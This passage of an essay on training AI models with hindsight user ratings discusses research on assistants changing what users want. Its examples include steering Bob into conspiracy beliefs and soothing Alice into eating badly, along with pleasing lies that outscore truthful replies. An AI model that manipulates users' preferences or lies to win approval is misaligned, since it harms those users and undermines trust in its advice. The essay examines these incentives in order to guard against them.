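In the cases so far, the user wanted the same things before and after the advice, and only judged or reported badly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when an assistant can change what its user wants. In one example, Alice asks for help to eat healthily and tells her assistant to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely pleased with the assistant, though she might have been horrified by this outcome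 when she first asked for help.

Carroll and colleagues represent a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions, with the symbol θ. The assistant's actions can change θ, and with it the score the person would give to the same events. Rating advice in retrospect corresponds to what they call the final reward:

final reward = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_final)

Here sₜ is the situation at step t, aₜ is what the assistant does, and sₜ₊₁ is the situation that follows. R is the score for that step. The sum covers every step, but every score is based on the person's final state of mind.

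In a second example, an assistant can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob currently scores each exposure at −100, but as a believer he would score it at 100. Leaving him alone scores 0 in this simplified version.

| Whose judgment counts | One exposure | Three exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Bob before any exposure | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 | 100 |
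| Bob afterwards | 100 | 300 |

Waiting for a later rating can increase an assistant's incentive to change its user. If the user rates each step as it happens, the assistant has to persist before changing the user improves its ratings, whereas a single exposure is enough if only the final rating counts.

The numbers can't show whether the change is bad. They could be identical if the assistant had coaxed Bob into a hobby that he disliked at first and came to love, and many people would approve of that. Judging the change by Bob's original wishes doesn't solve the problem either. If he were a conspiracy theorist to begin with, an assistant that served those wishes would try to keep him one.

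Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for whose judgment should count, and find that each one either rewards influence that people might object to or makes the assistant too cautious to be useful. One rule allows influence only if the person, in every state of mind they could reach, would prefer the result to having no assistant. In Bob's case, that rule allows the assistant only to do nothing. These are small invented models, so they show what training could reward but not how often real assistants change people this way.

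*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about real users. In a trial with OpenAI, people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, participants said whether they would choose to talk to AI about personal issues, and whether they would choose to talk to a person. They could say yes to both.

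| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |
| Everyone | 25.4% → 31.9% | 82.1% → 76.5% |

The difference between topics suggests that personal conversations caused the shift, since using ChatGPT for a month had little effect by itself. But the analysis covers only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The groups also differed at the start more than random assignment usually produces, perhaps because different kinds of people dropped out. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences, but that can't remove every difference between those who stayed. The answers also record what people said they would do, not whom they turned to.

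In two of Shi and colleagues' shorter experiments, people said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a chatbot or a human stranger, and the researchers then randomly assigned them one or the other. Among those assigned the chatbot, people who had asked for it rated the conversation more highly than people who had asked for a human, although a language model scored the chatbot's replies as equally empathetic in both groups. After talking for five minutes, 70.1% of those assigned the chatbot chose AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those assigned a person.

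Ratings could therefore rise as people come to prefer AI, even if its answers get no better. The effect over a month would probably be small. If people who prefer AI rated it one point higher, the 11.6-percentage-point shift in the personal group would raise the average rating by only 0.12 points. The shift may also be reasonable, since participants found the chatbot more supportive than they had expected and may have learned something about it. Neither the trial nor a follow-up rating can distinguish learning from undue influence.

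### What a fully informed person would want

Philosophers have proposed a standard that might settle such cases. On a full-information account, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. In Peter Railton's 1986 version, it is what this informed self would want the actual person to want. For example, a founder who knew everything would not need a longer pilot but would still want their uninformed self to run one.

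This account explains the appeal of later endorsement, since someone who has lived with a decision seems closer to being fully informed. But that person has experienced only the option they chose. The founder who launched a business doesn't know what keeping a salaried job would have been like.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that no single viewpoint would let a person take in all the lives they might lead. Some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. An adviser who knows every option can't experience first-hand the life of someone raised in a closed religious community with no idea of what the outside world offers. The adviser might live each life in turn and forget it before the next, but would have to compare them afterwards, and might value the same life differently depending on which one came last.

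Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a person might have no reason to defer to a fully informed version of themselves. How information affects people depends on their character, and to appreciate every possible life, the informed self would need capacities and sympathies that the actual person lacks. It might become a very different person as a result. A founder may love risk after ten years in business, though the same person might have come to love free evenings after ten years in a salaried job. In either case, they could sincerely endorse the advice that led them to that career.

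These objections are most serious when someone has to compare whole ways of life, and matter much less for the $30 loss. A founder who loves risk and one who loves free evenings can agree that they needed to know about the loss before borrowing, even if they disagree about what to do next. Carroll and colleagues' strictest rule blocks much else, but it might permit telling them.

### Making later ratings more reliable

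Developers could ask people to rate advice on what was knowable when the assistant gave it. Instructions can help people do this. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome gave it an average probability of 59%, which fell to 49% when they were told to judge as if they didn't know. But Baron and Hershey's students showed outcome bias even when they thought it was wrong, so it would be safer to give the original question and reply to separate raters who never learn the result. Using separate raters removes outcome and hindsight bias but also discards useful evidence. If the bankrupt supplier's public accounts had already shown heavy debts, the failure exposed something the assistant should have checked. Researchers could ask the user about such facts separately.

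Showing raters several possible outcomes keeps some of the benefit of hindsight. If a plan has an 80% chance of success, about one in five founders who follow it will see it fail. A rater who sees ten simulated outcomes has less than a 1% chance of seeing more failures than successes. This reduces the influence of luck, but the result depends on how well the simulator predicts the world. Showing more outcomes also doesn't determine whose preferences should be used to judge them.

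Randomly assigning people to different versions of an assistant evens out luck and memory errors that affect both groups equally, but one version can still change its users' standards more than the other. Researchers could detect this by asking everyone to rate the same invented replies before and after the trial. If users of a gentle assistant raised their rating of one flattering reply from 4.8 to 5.4 while users of a critical assistant stayed at 4.8, the gentle version would have made its users more tolerant of flattery. Someone would still have to decide which standard to use.

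Measures that don't depend on the user's opinion avoid that problem. The founder's debts and monthly income are the same whether or not the founder has come to like risk. Liang and colleagues used such a measure when they gave each purchase a utility score. But someone has to choose what to measure, and a founder may reasonably accept less money for more independence. A person who has left a marriage has no comparable records to check.

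None of these repairs makes honesty a requirement, because a user can be grateful for a lie and a lie can lead to a good outcome. Developers could subtract a penalty for false statements from the predicted rating, but a large enough gain in approval would outweigh it. With a penalty of 2 points, a lie that raises the predicted rating by 2.5 still scores half a point higher overall. If truthfulness is a constraint instead, the system rejects any reply it finds false or misleading, whatever its predicted rating, and compares only the remaining replies.

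Better ratings can still make the constraint easier to satisfy. Liang and colleagues found that models trained with hindsight only on shopping conversations also did better on general tests of truthfulness, while ordinary training made models worse. But hindsight training doesn't rule out false claims, as the dishwasher example showed.

The constraint is only as good as the check that enforces it. Suppose an assistant drafts 100 replies, 20 of them contain a pleasing lie, and the checker has an independent 5% chance of missing each lie. The chance that at least one gets through is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), and if users like the lies best, the system will select one that did. Developers need to test the checker on the replies the system selects, as well as on a random sample. The check also has to cover misleading omissions, such as leaving out the $30 loss. For questions with no agreed answer, such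 as whether independence is worth a lower income, the constraint can stop an assistant from misstating the facts or its own confidence, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining replies to give.
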